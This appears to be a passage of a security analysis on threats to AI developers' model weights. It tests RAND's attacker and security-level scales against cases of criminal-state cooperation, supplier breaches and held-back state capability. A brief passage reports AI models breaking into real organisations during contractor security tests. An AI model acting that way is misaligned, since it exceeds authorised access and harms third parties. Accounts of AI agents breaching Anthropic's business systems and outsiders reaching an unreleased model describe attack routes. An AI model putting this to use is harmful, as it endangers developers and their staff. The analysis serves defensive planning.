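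Lapsus$ is harder to place on the scale. Its members didn't resemble ten experienced professionals with $1 million, yet they stole secrets from companies with large security budgets. They succeeded partly because deception doesn't require much money or technical skill, and RAND's scores for social engineering allow for this. They were also willing to attract attention and risk prison, which RAND's categories barely describe.

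The label "criminal" is a poor guide to rank because it covers both teenagers with a phone and a group that spent two years preparing an attack. The evidence against the scale itself is weaker. Cl0p's campaigns mostly show strong tools combined with loose targeting, and in the most impressive Lapsus$ thefts, the victims' staff or login systems let the attackers in. Neither shows that criminals regularly defeat SL3 or SL4 defences, but both suggest that judging attackers by headcount and budget can badly underestimate what they will achieve against a company with weaker defences.

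### Chosen targets with strong defences

To find out whether criminals match states, researchers would need to know how often criminals succeed against well-defended targets they chose in advance. Existing counts mostly record victims and seldom describe their security before the attack.

A test of attackers' attributes would need a dataset that covers failed attacks and the defences each attacker met. The same dataset could be used here if it also recorded whether the attackers chose the company before they had a way in, how far they got, and what they took. It should separate direct attacks from those that came through a supplier. For example, *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a new ransomware group reached more than 40 shipping companies and port authorities through one IT provider. Counting this single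 break-in as 40 successes against chosen targets would exaggerate the group's ability.

Fourteen well-documented failures and no successes would be good evidence that criminals' chance of beating a given defence is below 20 percent, the most that RAND's lowest score allows. If their chance were 20 percent, they would fail 14 independent attempts in a row only about 4 percent of the time (0.8¹⁴). Showing that the defence stops at least 95 percent of attempts would take 59 failures without a success.

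Companies rarely publish their near misses, but Cloudflare did in 2022, and its account is more useful here than another list of victims. AI developers could share similar accounts with one another or with a government agency, without naming the employees who gave attackers their passwords.

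## Whether states and criminals act as separate attackers

A criminal group can work with a state instead of developing a state's abilities itself. RAND places criminal syndicates in OC3 and the standard operations of leading states in OC4, but hackers on the two sides trade with each other. A state may give criminals orders, money or protection from arrest, and criminals may supply stolen passwords or computers they have already broken into. Some of these exchanges make an operation more capable, but those that only make it cheaper or harder to trace matter much less for a ranking.

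### Protection in return for hacking

The break-in at Yahoo is one of the best-documented cases of a state directing criminals. *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, published by the U.S. Department of Justice in March 2017, alleges that two officers of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, worked with two hackers from 2014. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most-wanted cybercriminals. Police in Europe had arrested him in 2013, but he escaped to Russia, where the officers put him to work instead of detaining him.

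In late 2014 Belan stole at least part of Yahoo's user database, which covered more than 500 million accounts. He also got into Yahoo's internal tool for managing accounts. When people log in to a website, it gives their browser a cookie, a small file that keeps them logged in. The conspirators used the stolen information to forge cookies and opened at least 6,500 accounts without passwords. The accounts belonged to Russian journalists, American and Russian officials, and employees of other companies. If a target also had an account with another email provider, the officers paid the second hacker, Karim Baratov, to break into it.

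In return, the officers told Belan about the FSB's hacking investigations and how it identified hackers, which would have helped him avoid arrest abroad. A criminal syndicate can't easily buy that kind of help. Most of this account remains an allegation, although Baratov later pleaded guilty. The case resembles weight theft more than most hacking cases do, because Belan took trade secrets, including source code, from a technology company.

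Russian intelligence also used an established gang, Evil Corp. Britain's National Crime Agency reports in *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) that the gang extorted at least $300 million from its victims and that, before 2019, the intelligence services tasked it with attacking and spying on NATO allies. Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB official and the father-in-law of the gang's leader, was central to this relationship. After the United States charged the leader in 2019, Benderskiy used his influence to keep the Russian authorities away from the gang.

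According to The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy*, American prosecutors also alleged that the leader used his access to victims' computers to obtain confidential documents for the FSB. So the state could benefit from break-ins that the gang carried out for money. But Western officials told The Record that Evil Corp's ties to the state were exceptional. Neither account gives an example of a theft that required both the gang and the state.

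### Borrowed access

A state can use criminals' access without employing them or even telling them. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) describes Secret Blizzard, which the US government attributes to the FSB. Microsoft believes the group used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in seven years. One was a Pakistan-based espionage group, whose servers Secret Blizzard took over to reach Afghan government computers.

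A second report that month covers criminal malware. Criminals often use a program called Amadey to install currency miners on victims' computers. In March and April 2024, Microsoft observed Secret Blizzard using computers in Ukraine that already had Amadey on them. The group worked in three stages:

1. It used Amadey to download a small program of its own.
2. It surveyed the more promising computers, such as those connected through Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian front-line units often use.
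3. It installed its own backdoor on the computers it wanted to spy on.

Microsoft didn't know whether Secret Blizzard had paid for this access or hijacked it. Google Threat Intelligence Group could not confirm the Amadey case, but in 2022 it had found roughly the same group doing something similar. Andromeda, an old piece of criminal malware, was still contacting web addresses whose registrations had expired. The group re-registered them and could then send instructions to computers that someone else had infected years earlier.

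Stolen passwords can serve the same purpose. In late 2021, Google's researchers reported that hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered European organisations with login details that another party's malware had probably stolen. If an AI developer's security staff find a cryptocurrency miner on a researcher's laptop and simply delete it, they may miss a state attacker that has already got in the same way.

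Access can also pass from state hackers to criminals. CISA's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024) describes a group that stole sensitive technical data for the Iranian government. It also broke into American schools, hospitals and financial institutions and gave ransomware criminals access in return for a share of the ransoms. The group helped the criminals lock the victims' networks and plan the extortion.

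The Iranian hackers hid their nationality from their criminal partners. The FBI thought Iran's government had probably not approved the arrangement, because the hackers worried about the government monitoring their cryptocurrency. Defenders therefore can't assume that a state's hackers will use their access only for the state. However, the group usually got in through flaws in internet-facing devices, for which CISA recommended ordinary updates. An OC3 group could probably have exploited many of those flaws itself, so the partnership may have made the criminals faster without giving them a new ability.

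### Hackers with two employers

Some hackers work both for a state and for themselves. In 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi (*Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*). Prosecutors alleged that the two had stolen from hundreds of victims over more than ten years, sometimes for China's main intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and sometimes for profit. They also alleged that, in at least one case, the pair had threatened to publish a company's source code unless it paid.

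The pair mostly exploited publicly known flaws, but according to prosecutors, an MSS officer gave Li malware when he had difficulty breaking into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group. A ranking based on team size would put the two near the bottom and would not account for this support.

Li and Dong also stole terabytes of data, but from many victims over many years, which is easier to hide than copying terabytes of weights from one company.

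What such hackers steal can benefit other groups. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*, also from 2020, links five Chinese hackers to attacks on more than 100 organisations. They stole source code and altered software companies' products to reach those companies' customers, but they also ran ransomware and cryptocurrency-mining schemes. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers APT41 most likely an MSS contractor, and found that other Chinese espionage groups later used digital certificates APT41 had stolen. A certificate identifies who made a piece of software, so a stolen one can make malware look like a trusted company's product.

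The Chinese company i-Soon sold hacking services and stolen data to the state. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) reports that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the police. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, i-Soon sometimes hacked at an agency's request, and sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had stolen. It also trained police officers to hack and advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", though the advertisement doesn't prove that it had one.

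Freelancers took part in the same market. The FBI describes a hacker who told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "break into a big target". He hoped to earn enough from the stolen American data to buy a car.

This market could increase the risk to model weights even if it makes no attacker more capable. A criminal group may have no use for a stolen model, but it has a reason to take one if it knows a government that will pay. According to the Justice Department, quoted by SecurityWeek, China's hacking contractors "cast a wide net to identify vulnerable computers" and then looked for information they could sell. A state could therefore obtain a developer's weights without ever having planned an operation against that developer.

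North Korea's government commits cybercrime itself. Google's researchers say that one group, APT43, steals cryptocurrency to pay for its spying, and they suspect that another, APT45, has developed ransomware. They also cite a United Nations estimate that North Korean hackers stole about $3 billion in cryptocurrency between 2017 and 2023. That is roughly $430 million a year, enough to fund about 43 operations at RAND's maximum budget for OC4, although the government presumably spends much of it on other things.

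North Korea also sends IT workers to get remote jobs under false identities, and paid helpers abroad receive their company laptops. The workers are sent mainly to earn money, but some have used their access to help with break-ins or to extort their employers. RAND gives attackers below OC4 the lowest score for placing an agent in a job. These workers fit that ranking because a state sends them, but an employer who gets a ransom demand from one might reasonably mistake it for ordinary crime.

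When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero in February 2026, it also named two men whom teiss describes as members of the Trickbot crime gang. One of them had set up another exploit brokerage. This suggests that criminals and states' suppliers take part in the same trade, but not that the gang used a state's exploits.

RomCom, a criminal group that began spying on Ukraine in 2022, has used zero-days in Microsoft Word, Firefox and Windows. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers this unusual for criminals and is unsure how RomCom is connected to the Russian state. A state may have supplied the exploits, but Cl0p's use of zero-days shows that criminals can obtain them without known state help.

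### How partners can outrank their members

A partnership might defeat a defence that stops each partner alone, because the partners can rely on whichever of them is stronger on each attribute. The profiles below illustrate this with invented scores from 1 to 5.

| Attribute | Criminal group | State team | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing access to the developer | 4 | 1 | 4 |
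| Protection from arrest | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The partnership dominates both members, which happens whenever two incomparable attackers pool everything they have. If the criminals' access were only 1, the state would gain nothing on these attributes by working with them.

Pooling is therefore a problem for a single scale only if real attackers don't follow the order the scale assumes. If every state operation were at least as good as every criminal one in all respects, criminals could add only people and money to a state operation. That would seldom matter, because an OC3 budget of $1 million adds little to an OC4 budget of $10 million.

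A two-step theft shows how large the gain could be. Suppose an attacker must get into the developer's network and then copy the weights from a better-protected system. The probabilities are again invented, and the steps are assumed to be independent.

| Attacker | Gets in | Copies the weights | Completes the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Standard state operation | 20% | 60% | 12% |
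| The two together | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The partners are three times as likely to succeed as the state alone. But the second step is no easier for them than for the state alone, so a strong defence around the weights would still limit their chance of success.

### Choosing a rank in advance

RAND's scale can accommodate these cases because it ranks operations, so a joint operation belongs in whichever category its combined resources reach. The Yahoo conspiracy had only four named members, which suggests OC3 or lower. But an intelligence service protected it, and RAND lists legal cover among the state resources of OC4, so OC4 would be a reasonable rank.

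This works well for classifying an attack after investigators have explained it, but a defender has to choose a security level beforehand, often without knowing who is working with whom. In 2014, Yahoo's security staff could have learned from public charges that Belan was a criminal suspected of attacking three online retailers, but not that the FSB was helping him.

Even rare partnerships between states and criminals could affect which security level a developer chooses. Suppose a developer faces ten serious criminal operations a year, and one in 20 has a state's help. If the operations are independent, the chance of facing at least one joint operation that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A developer that chose SL3 because it thought only criminals were interested would be poorly prepared for a joint operation.

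A developer already at SL4 has less to worry about, because it has prepared for 100 people with a state's resources and a typical criminal partner wouldn't add much to that. A partner with unusually good access could add more, such as a gang that already controls an administrator's account. The developer's measures against insiders should help, but it may not have tested them against someone with a state's tools.

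### Why partners hold back

Real partners rarely pool everything, because they may not trust each other and either can expose the other. Belan used his access to Yahoo to look for credit card numbers, redirect search traffic for commissions and steal contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, which gave Yahoo more chances to notice him. But a careless partner doesn't always ruin an operation quickly. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the conspirators kept their access to Yahoo's networks until September 2016, almost two years after the database theft.

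Contractors can also reveal their clients. In February 2024 someone published internal documents from i-Soon that described its work for Chinese agencies. A state that gives its tools to a partner also risks the partner reusing or reselling them. Once developers lose control of a set of tools, it can spread from group to group, as Coruna did.

Partners therefore can't pool secrecy the way they pool tools or access. If the state team scores 5 for secrecy and the criminals score 2, their joint operation may be closer to 2, because either partner can give it away. When the profile includes secrecy, the partnership no longer dominates the state team, because it has better access but is easier to discover. The state has to decide which matters more.

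The two-step theft gives a rough idea of when cooperation helps the state. Working with a partner raises the state's chance of success from 12 to 36 percent. If exposure by the partner would end the operation, the state is still more likely to succeed with the partner as long as the chance of exposure is below two-thirds (1 − 12/36).

A top-priority (OC5) operation might have a 55 percent chance of getting in and then an 80 percent chance of copying the weights, which gives a 44 percent chance of success overall. The criminals' better access would raise this only to 48 percent. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were below about 8 percent (1 − 44/48), and that threshold would be lower if the state also cared about losing its best tools. This suggests that partnerships are more useful to standard operations than to OC5 operations.

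But a state can use criminals' access without telling them about the whole operation. It can buy a password without explaining why it wants it, or pay a hacker to get into one account, as the FSB officers allegedly did with Baratov. Secret Blizzard didn't need the Pakistan-based group's trust, because it took over the group's servers. Mistrust is a good reason to doubt that criminals will join a state's most secret operations, but a weaker reason to doubt that the state will use their access in those operations.

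Borrowed access has practical limits too. Microsoft points out that the group that first broke in chose the victims, so they may not be the ones the state wants. If that group is careless, its malware may also trigger an alarm that exposes the state's hackers. In its report on Ukraine, Microsoft judged the method less useful against networks with good monitoring, which can detect both groups. A well-defended AI developer might therefore be harder to attack this way than a soldier's laptop.

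### Better thefts or cheaper ones

States have reasons to work with criminals even when it doesn't make targeted theft more likely to succeed. Google's researchers emphasise lower costs and deniability, and the FBI also mentions deniability. The Iranian hackers wanted a share of the ransoms. So even a long list of partnerships would not show that working with criminals improves a state's chances of stealing a particular target.

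The most convincing evidence would be a case in which a state chose a well-defended company, failed to get in by itself, and then succeeded with access that criminals supplied. The Yahoo case meets part of this test, because the officers wanted to spy on particular people and Belan supplied the access. But the indictment doesn't establish that the FSB had tried and failed to break into Yahoo without him. The MSS officer did help Li after a failure, but in that case the state was assisting the hacker.

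Comparing success rates alone could mislead. If states used partners mostly for easy targets, joint operations would succeed more often even when the partners contributed nothing. Researchers would do better to compare attempts on the same company before and after a partner joined. Leaked records from contractors could help if they included failed attempts, the dates of each task and what the client supplied.

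Victims also hold some of the evidence. Google's researchers connected the 2021 break-ins to criminal malware partly because an analysis of one target's computers found an infection from shortly before the intruders obtained a login token. In Ukraine, Microsoft first saw some of Secret Blizzard's tools weeks or months after the original infection. A developer that keeps detailed records of minor infections for a year or more would have a better chance of finding out whether a second attacker had used those infections.

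## Whether attackers go around strong defences through weaker partners

A state that uses a criminal's way into a company is taking an easier route. Attackers of every rank can also take an easier route through a third party, meaning a supplier, contractor or other partner whose systems or staff connect to the victim's. If they usually do, the easiest route that a developer has left open may matter more than the attacker's rank.

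### A model of the cheapest route

A route to the weights is a series of steps that ends with the attacker holding a copy. Each step takes money and time and carries a risk of getting caught. An attacker who knows all the routes will take the one whose steps add up to the least money, time and risk combined, so that route determines how hard the weights are to steal.

Suppose there are three routes to a developer's weights. The costs are invented and in arbitrary units.

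| Route | State | Gang |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 3 | 9 |
| Through a partner | 5 | 2 |
| Bribery | 4 | 8 |
| **Cheapest route** | **3** | **2** |

The gang gets in more cheaply than the state, although it is much worse at direct attacks and at bribery. The developer's choices then determine which attacker is ahead:

| What the developer does | State's cost | Gang's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 |
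| Closes the partner route | 3 | 8 |
| Makes a direct attack ten times dearer | 4 | 2 |
| Does both | 4 | 8 |

Closing the partner route reverses the attackers' order, even though neither one's skill has changed. Making a direct attack ten times more expensive achieves very little. The state's cost of attacking directly rises from 3 to 30, but the state switches to bribery, which costs 4. The gang would not have attacked directly anyway, so its cost stays at 2.

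Strengthening one route cannot make an attack harder than it would be by the next-easiest route. A developer could therefore spend heavily on its own network and gain almost no protection.

However, the gang can beat the state only if at least one route is cheaper for the gang. A state that could match the gang's costs on every route could copy the gang's best choice and pay no more. The example therefore requires that neither attacker matches the other on every route. RAND's experts gave each higher category of attacker at least as good a chance of success as the categories below it on every attack vector. If real costs follow the same pattern, even a very weak supplier won't put a gang ahead of a state.

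Real costs may not always follow the ranking of attackers. A gang may already have a supplier's password from an earlier theft, and it may care less than the state about getting caught. But this advantage can disappear if the gang sells its access. If buying that access would bring the state's total cost down to 2.5, the state would use the partner route too. Closing that route can therefore protect a developer against states as well as gangs.

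### Attacks through suppliers

In March 2011, the security company RSA announced that intruders had stolen information about SecurID, its system of small devices that display a changing login code. The intruders had emailed RSA's staff a spreadsheet containing a zero-day exploit. In May someone attacked Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer that used SecurID, and RSA later confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen information. Lockheed Martin said it had detected the attack quickly and lost no customer, programme or employee data. The information stolen from RSA had helped the attackers get past one layer of Lockheed Martin's defences, but the other layers appear to have stopped them.

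The Cloud Hopper campaign targeted managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems and therefore hold administrators' passwords for many clients. From about 2014, a group known as APT10 broke into several providers and used the providers' ordinary connections to enter clients' networks. In 2018 American prosecutors charged two alleged members and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The victims were in at least 12 countries. A thief who takes over such a provider may need few further exploits, because the provider's normal work already gives it much of the access the thief wants.

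A theft in August 2025 shows how much the victim's own defences can still matter. Salesloft's Drift, a chat tool for company websites, could connect to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their sales records, using tokens that let one program into another without a password. Thieves stole these tokens and used them to copy records from hundreds of companies. They searched the records for passwords and cloud keys that might get them into other systems.

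Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data, replaced them, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The thieves also tried to get into the Salesforce account of Okta, a company that manages logins, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta and Cloudflare had the same weak supplier and faced the same thieves, so the different outcomes had little to do with the attacker's rank.

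RAND lists similar cases involving very different attackers. The thieves who took financial information on 110 million customers of the US retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor. A group based in China entered the US government's personnel office with a login stolen from a subcontractor. The operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme reportedly began with attacks on five suppliers.

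Attackers ranging from criminals to leading states have used third parties, but that doesn't show that third parties were their easiest route. Nobody outside these operations knows how hard a direct attack would have been. Public records probably also make attacks through partners look more common than they are, because one breach at a supplier can lead hundreds of customers to publish notices, while a company that defeats a direct attack usually has no reason to announce it.

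### Supplier breaches at AI developers

The analytics company Mixpanel tracked how people used the website for OpenAI's developer tools. In November 2025 an intruder copied some of Mixpanel's data. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the attack began with a deceptive text message. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords, payment details or conversations. The intruder did not get into OpenAI's systems. Mixpanel discovered the break-in by 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November, so for about two weeks OpenAI could not tell exactly which customers to warn.

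A case in April 2026 involved a much more sensitive product, Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Members of an online chat group got access to it through a contractor's systems. *Anthropic's too dangerous to release AI model was accessed by Discord group* (News Anarchist, 2026) reports that they used it for harmless things such as building simple websites, and quotes Anthropic as saying it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor. A specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) thought the group had needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

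The unauthorized access to Claude Mythos may have involved security failures at several companies. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access to an earlier breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and the Mercor breach to one at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to AI models. Fake security credentials from another supplier, Delve, allegedly led to the LiteLLM breach. Anthropic may have had no contract with LiteLLM or Delve, and so no direct way to check either of them.

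The group could query Mythos, but this did not give it the weights. The intruders at Fireworks AI came closer and reached incomplete weights, partly through an outside cloud provider. Those weights belonged to Fireworks' customers, so Fireworks was itself a third party.

### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

An authorised test is the most useful case for comparing routes. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, reported that it had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents took under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outsiders look for flaws in Anthropic's systems. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting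 transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement to the *Washington Post* that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up. So the same team attacked the same company by two routes, and the one through a supplier was much easier. This is better evidence that attackers take the easiest route than a list of supplier breaches in which nobody also tried attacking the company directly.

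The comparison is limited because Cathedral may have learned something from its failed attempt that helped with the next one, and because the cheaper route gave access to less valuable material. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing.

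An unnamed American official quoted by Tangermann took the intrusion as a warning about China, because "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" had managed it. The official assumed that attackers fall on a single scale, so a state can do whatever a start-up can. That assumption is plausible for this route, but Cathedral is a poor example of a low-ranked attacker. It had raised $160 million, and it had less reason than a criminal to fear prison because Anthropic had invited the testing.

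### Whether the route leads to the weights

A supplier breach can lead an attacker to the weights only if the supplier holds a copy, can log in to systems that hold one, or provides something that runs on those systems. Mixpanel apparently did none of these. Its breach was a loss for OpenAI's customers, but it is almost no evidence of how well OpenAI protected its weights.

In the model, the cost of a route includes every step. Getting into Anthropic's business systems may have cost Cathedral 1, but if getting from there to the weights would have cost another 15, the whole route would have cost 16. A direct attack on the weights, at 9, would then have cost less. Cathedral's 12 hours cover only getting into the business systems.

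A breach that doesn't itself give access to the weights can still make another route cheaper. Knowing what Anthropic's engineers earn and which of them work on its best models would help an attacker bribe one. If salary records and messages stolen from the supplier reduced the state's cost of bribery from 4 to 2, bribery would become its cheapest route, even though the supplier had no connection to the weights.

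The most valuable defences are therefore those that attackers must get past whichever route they take. In the example, making a direct attack ten times as expensive raised the state's cost by only 1. A barrier around the weights that added 5 to the cost of each of the three routes would raise the state's cost from 3 to 8 and the gang's from 2 to 7.

One such barrier is SL4's hardware limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND gives the example of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), that is 50 gigabytes a year, so copying all of them would take 20 years. The limit applies whether the thief came in through a supplier, a software flaw or a corrupt employee.

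But a thief may not need the whole file, because compressed weights can work nearly as well and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. If a tenth of the file were enough, the theft would take two years. RAND recommends setting the limit on the assumption that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file. Its experts also disagreed about whether such limits work without hindering legitimate use.

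A limit also protects only the copies of the weights behind it. If a cloud host or a customer keeps another copy on less secure machines, that copy may be the easiest to steal.

### What the security levels require of suppliers

RAND's levels do not ignore third parties. They include requirements for suppliers from SL1 upwards, and these become much stricter:

| Level | Main requirements for suppliers |
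|---|---|
| SL1 | The developer checks the security reputation of important software before using it. |
| SL2 | The security team reviews every new supplier, and suppliers' standards have to meet the developer's requirements. |
| SL3 | Any supplier that could reach sensitive material must prove to be about as secure as the developer. No outside service has access to the weights. |
| SL4 | No third party may enter the protected systems around the weights. The developer uses only hardware whose code has passed an audit, and verifies how suppliers built their software. |
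| SL5 | Software and hardware come from the developer itself or from extremely reliable sources, such as those the national security community recommends. |

A developer that met every SL4 requirement would have closed most of the routes described above. The view that attackers take the easiest route is therefore more a warning about how a company might claim a level than an objection to the levels themselves. RAND warns that strength against one attack vector does not make up for a gap in another. Similarly, if a developer's own systems meet SL4 but the host that stores its weights meets only SL2, the weights have SL2 protection.

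The SL3 requirement covers all sensitive material, not just the weights. If staff messages about unreleased models count as sensitive, every program that can access those messages has to come from a supplier with SL3 security. Few makers of sales or personnel software are likely to be protected against their own insiders and criminal syndicates. A developer can keep sensitive discussions where these programs can't access them, which may be easier than raising the security of every company that makes them.

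A developer can also reduce the risk to its weights, without making any supplier more secure, by giving fewer suppliers useful access. Suppose a developer has 100 suppliers, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If only five of the suppliers connect to systems near the weights, the chance of a breach at at least one of those five is about 5 percent.

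### Whether developers can impose their own level

A developer has the most power over small contractors because it can stop using them. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel after the breach, began more security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. Anthropic disabled the software that Cathedral exploited and turned it back on only after the supplier confirmed a fix, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's findings for the *Washington Post*, thought that third-party applications were a difficult problem for companies generally but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

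Both companies acted after the event, however, and it is harder to know beforehand whether a contractor is doing what it promised. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into real organisations during security tests on systems belonging to Irregular, an outside contractor. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left these systems connected to the internet.

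Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* notes that neither company knew about the connection until extra monitoring revealed it. The earliest incident dated from April. The systems were separate from Anthropic's own, so the error did not open a route to Anthropic's internal network.

Irregular is a security specialist, and one of its founders, Dan Lahav, was a lead author of RAND's 2024 study. If a developer and a contractor with that much expertise can both overlook an internet connection, a security questionnaire is unlikely to reveal such mistakes at an ordinary supplier. Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies* reports that Anthropic has since promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on".

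Cloud hosts are harder to control. Many developers store and run their models in data centres owned by much larger companies, and few could move elsewhere quickly. At SL3, a developer can ask for machines not shared with other customers. RAND suspects that the isolation required at SL4 isn't feasible with a standard cloud service, though a host might provide it through a more specialised one. A very large customer may be able to insist on such a service, but a smaller developer probably has to accept what the host sells.

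Even a careful customer cannot correct a host's internal mistakes. In 2023, hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that let them create fake login tokens, and used it to enter accounts at dozens of organisations. The organisations could not replace the key themselves because it belonged to Microsoft.

Chip makers are perhaps the hardest partners to secure. SL4 requires an audit of the code in every piece of hardware, and RAND describes AI processors and network cards as a particularly large gap. Few companies supply these chips, and a developer that rejected every supplier could not train its models.

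In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, argues that there isn't time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. Developers will therefore need other controls to make up for parts they can't fully trust. One example is limiting how much data can leave, although developers would also have to trust the manufacturer of the device that does this. Like RAND, Thiergart expects SL5 to need the government's help, but he also expects it to need help from the large cloud companies.

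A developer also can't expect much from requiring suppliers to match its own security if that security is modest. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3. A supplier could match a developer at SL2 and still be an easy target for a criminal syndicate.

### Testing the route through a supplier

A certificate from a supplier is weak evidence that it meets the developer's level, especially if the allegation about Delve is correct. It would be more convincing to let skilled testers start with everything that a supplier has and see how far they get:

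1. The developer lists every third party that holds weights, can log in to systems near them, or provides something that runs on those systems.
2. It gives the testers the same access, such as a contractor's working account or control over one of the supplier's programs.
3. The testers try to reach a dummy file the size of the real weights and copy it out.
4. They record how long each step took, what it cost and which defence stopped them.

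Much of this would extend tests that RAND already recommends. At SL3, an elite outside team tests the system using employees' login details and any other access that would help. At SL4, the developer also places software next to the weights and has it keep trying to contact the internet. Such checks are worthwhile even on networks that are supposed to be isolated. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on secret government networks of this kind.

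The same testers should also try to get in from outside and with an ordinary employee's account. The developer could then compare the total cost of each route to the same file, a comparison that Cathedral's test did not allow. If the route through a supplier were by far the cheapest, the developer should spend its next million dollars on closing it, regardless of the rank of the attacker it fears most.

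Repeating the exercise with a weaker and a stronger team would test the ranking. If the stronger team needed fewer resources on every route, the scale would have ranked the two correctly. If the weaker team did better until the developer closed a supplier's access, as in the example, their order would depend on the developer's defences as well as on the attackers.

Some routes would still be hard to test. A developer can't lawfully break into its cloud host without permission, and testers who tried to bribe real employees would badly damage trust. The developer could negotiate the right to test its host before signing a contract, when it has the most influence, but it would probably have to rely on estimates for bribery.

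## What visible attacks reveal about the strongest states

An attacker that takes the easiest route into a company reveals little about what else it could have done. A state that gets in with a fake email may have nothing better, or it may be saving a better tool for a harder target. Held-back capability, the tools and access an attacker has but does not use on ordinary targets, matters most at the top of RAND's scale. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 needs to know what the strongest states could do, but most of the evidence is about the attacks they chose to carry out.

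### Why a capable state uses simple tools

Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, distinguishes sophisticated attackers from sophisticated operations in the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*. He argues that even the best hackers have good reason to use the simplest tool that will do the job. Public tools are cheap, and staff may already know how to use them. They also help hide who is behind an attack, because investigators get fewer clues from code that anyone can download than from code that only one agency has.

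Using a rare tool can also expose it. If investigators find an unusual program on one victim's computer, they can search for it on others and uncover many operations at once. When Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group in 2015, investigators found the group's code on important targets around the world.

The group had been more careful with one of its best tools, which hid code in a hard drive's firmware, the software that runs the drive. The code survived even if the owner wiped the disk. According to Buchanan, researchers believe the group used this tool just five times. An analyst could have studied dozens of the group's other attacks without learning that the tool existed.

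A state can also make its attack look like the work of criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *Trouble Squared* (Muncaster, 2024), points out that a government that rents criminals' tools and servers leaves the same traces as the criminals. He adds that attackers sometimes use a crude attack to distract from a sophisticated one against a valuable target.

Victims' accounts can mislead in the opposite direction, by exaggerating the attacker's skill. The British telecoms company TalkTalk called a 2015 breach "sophisticated and coordinated". After another breach that year, police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old, and at least one of the break-ins reportedly used a years-old method. Buchanan notes that companies have reasons to exaggerate, since a brilliant attacker makes their security look less negligent and may strengthen an insurance claim.

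### How the NSA chose its exploits

Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden show how one agency rationed its tools. In October 2013, Bruce Schneier's *How the NSA Thinks About Secrecy and Risk* described FOXACID, a set of NSA servers that attacked people's web browsers. By the time the NSA had tricked someone into visiting one of these servers, it knew who the person was and how valuable their information might be. The system then chose an exploit to match:

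| Target | Exploit the NSA might use |
|---|---|
| High value | A rare zero-day |
| Low value | A less valuable exploit |
| Low value and technically skilled | An exploit for a flaw that is already public |

Under the NSA's rules, skilled targets got worse exploits because they were more likely to notice the attack. A leading AI developer would be both valuable and skilled, so the NSA would have reasons both to use a zero-day against it and to save the zero-day.

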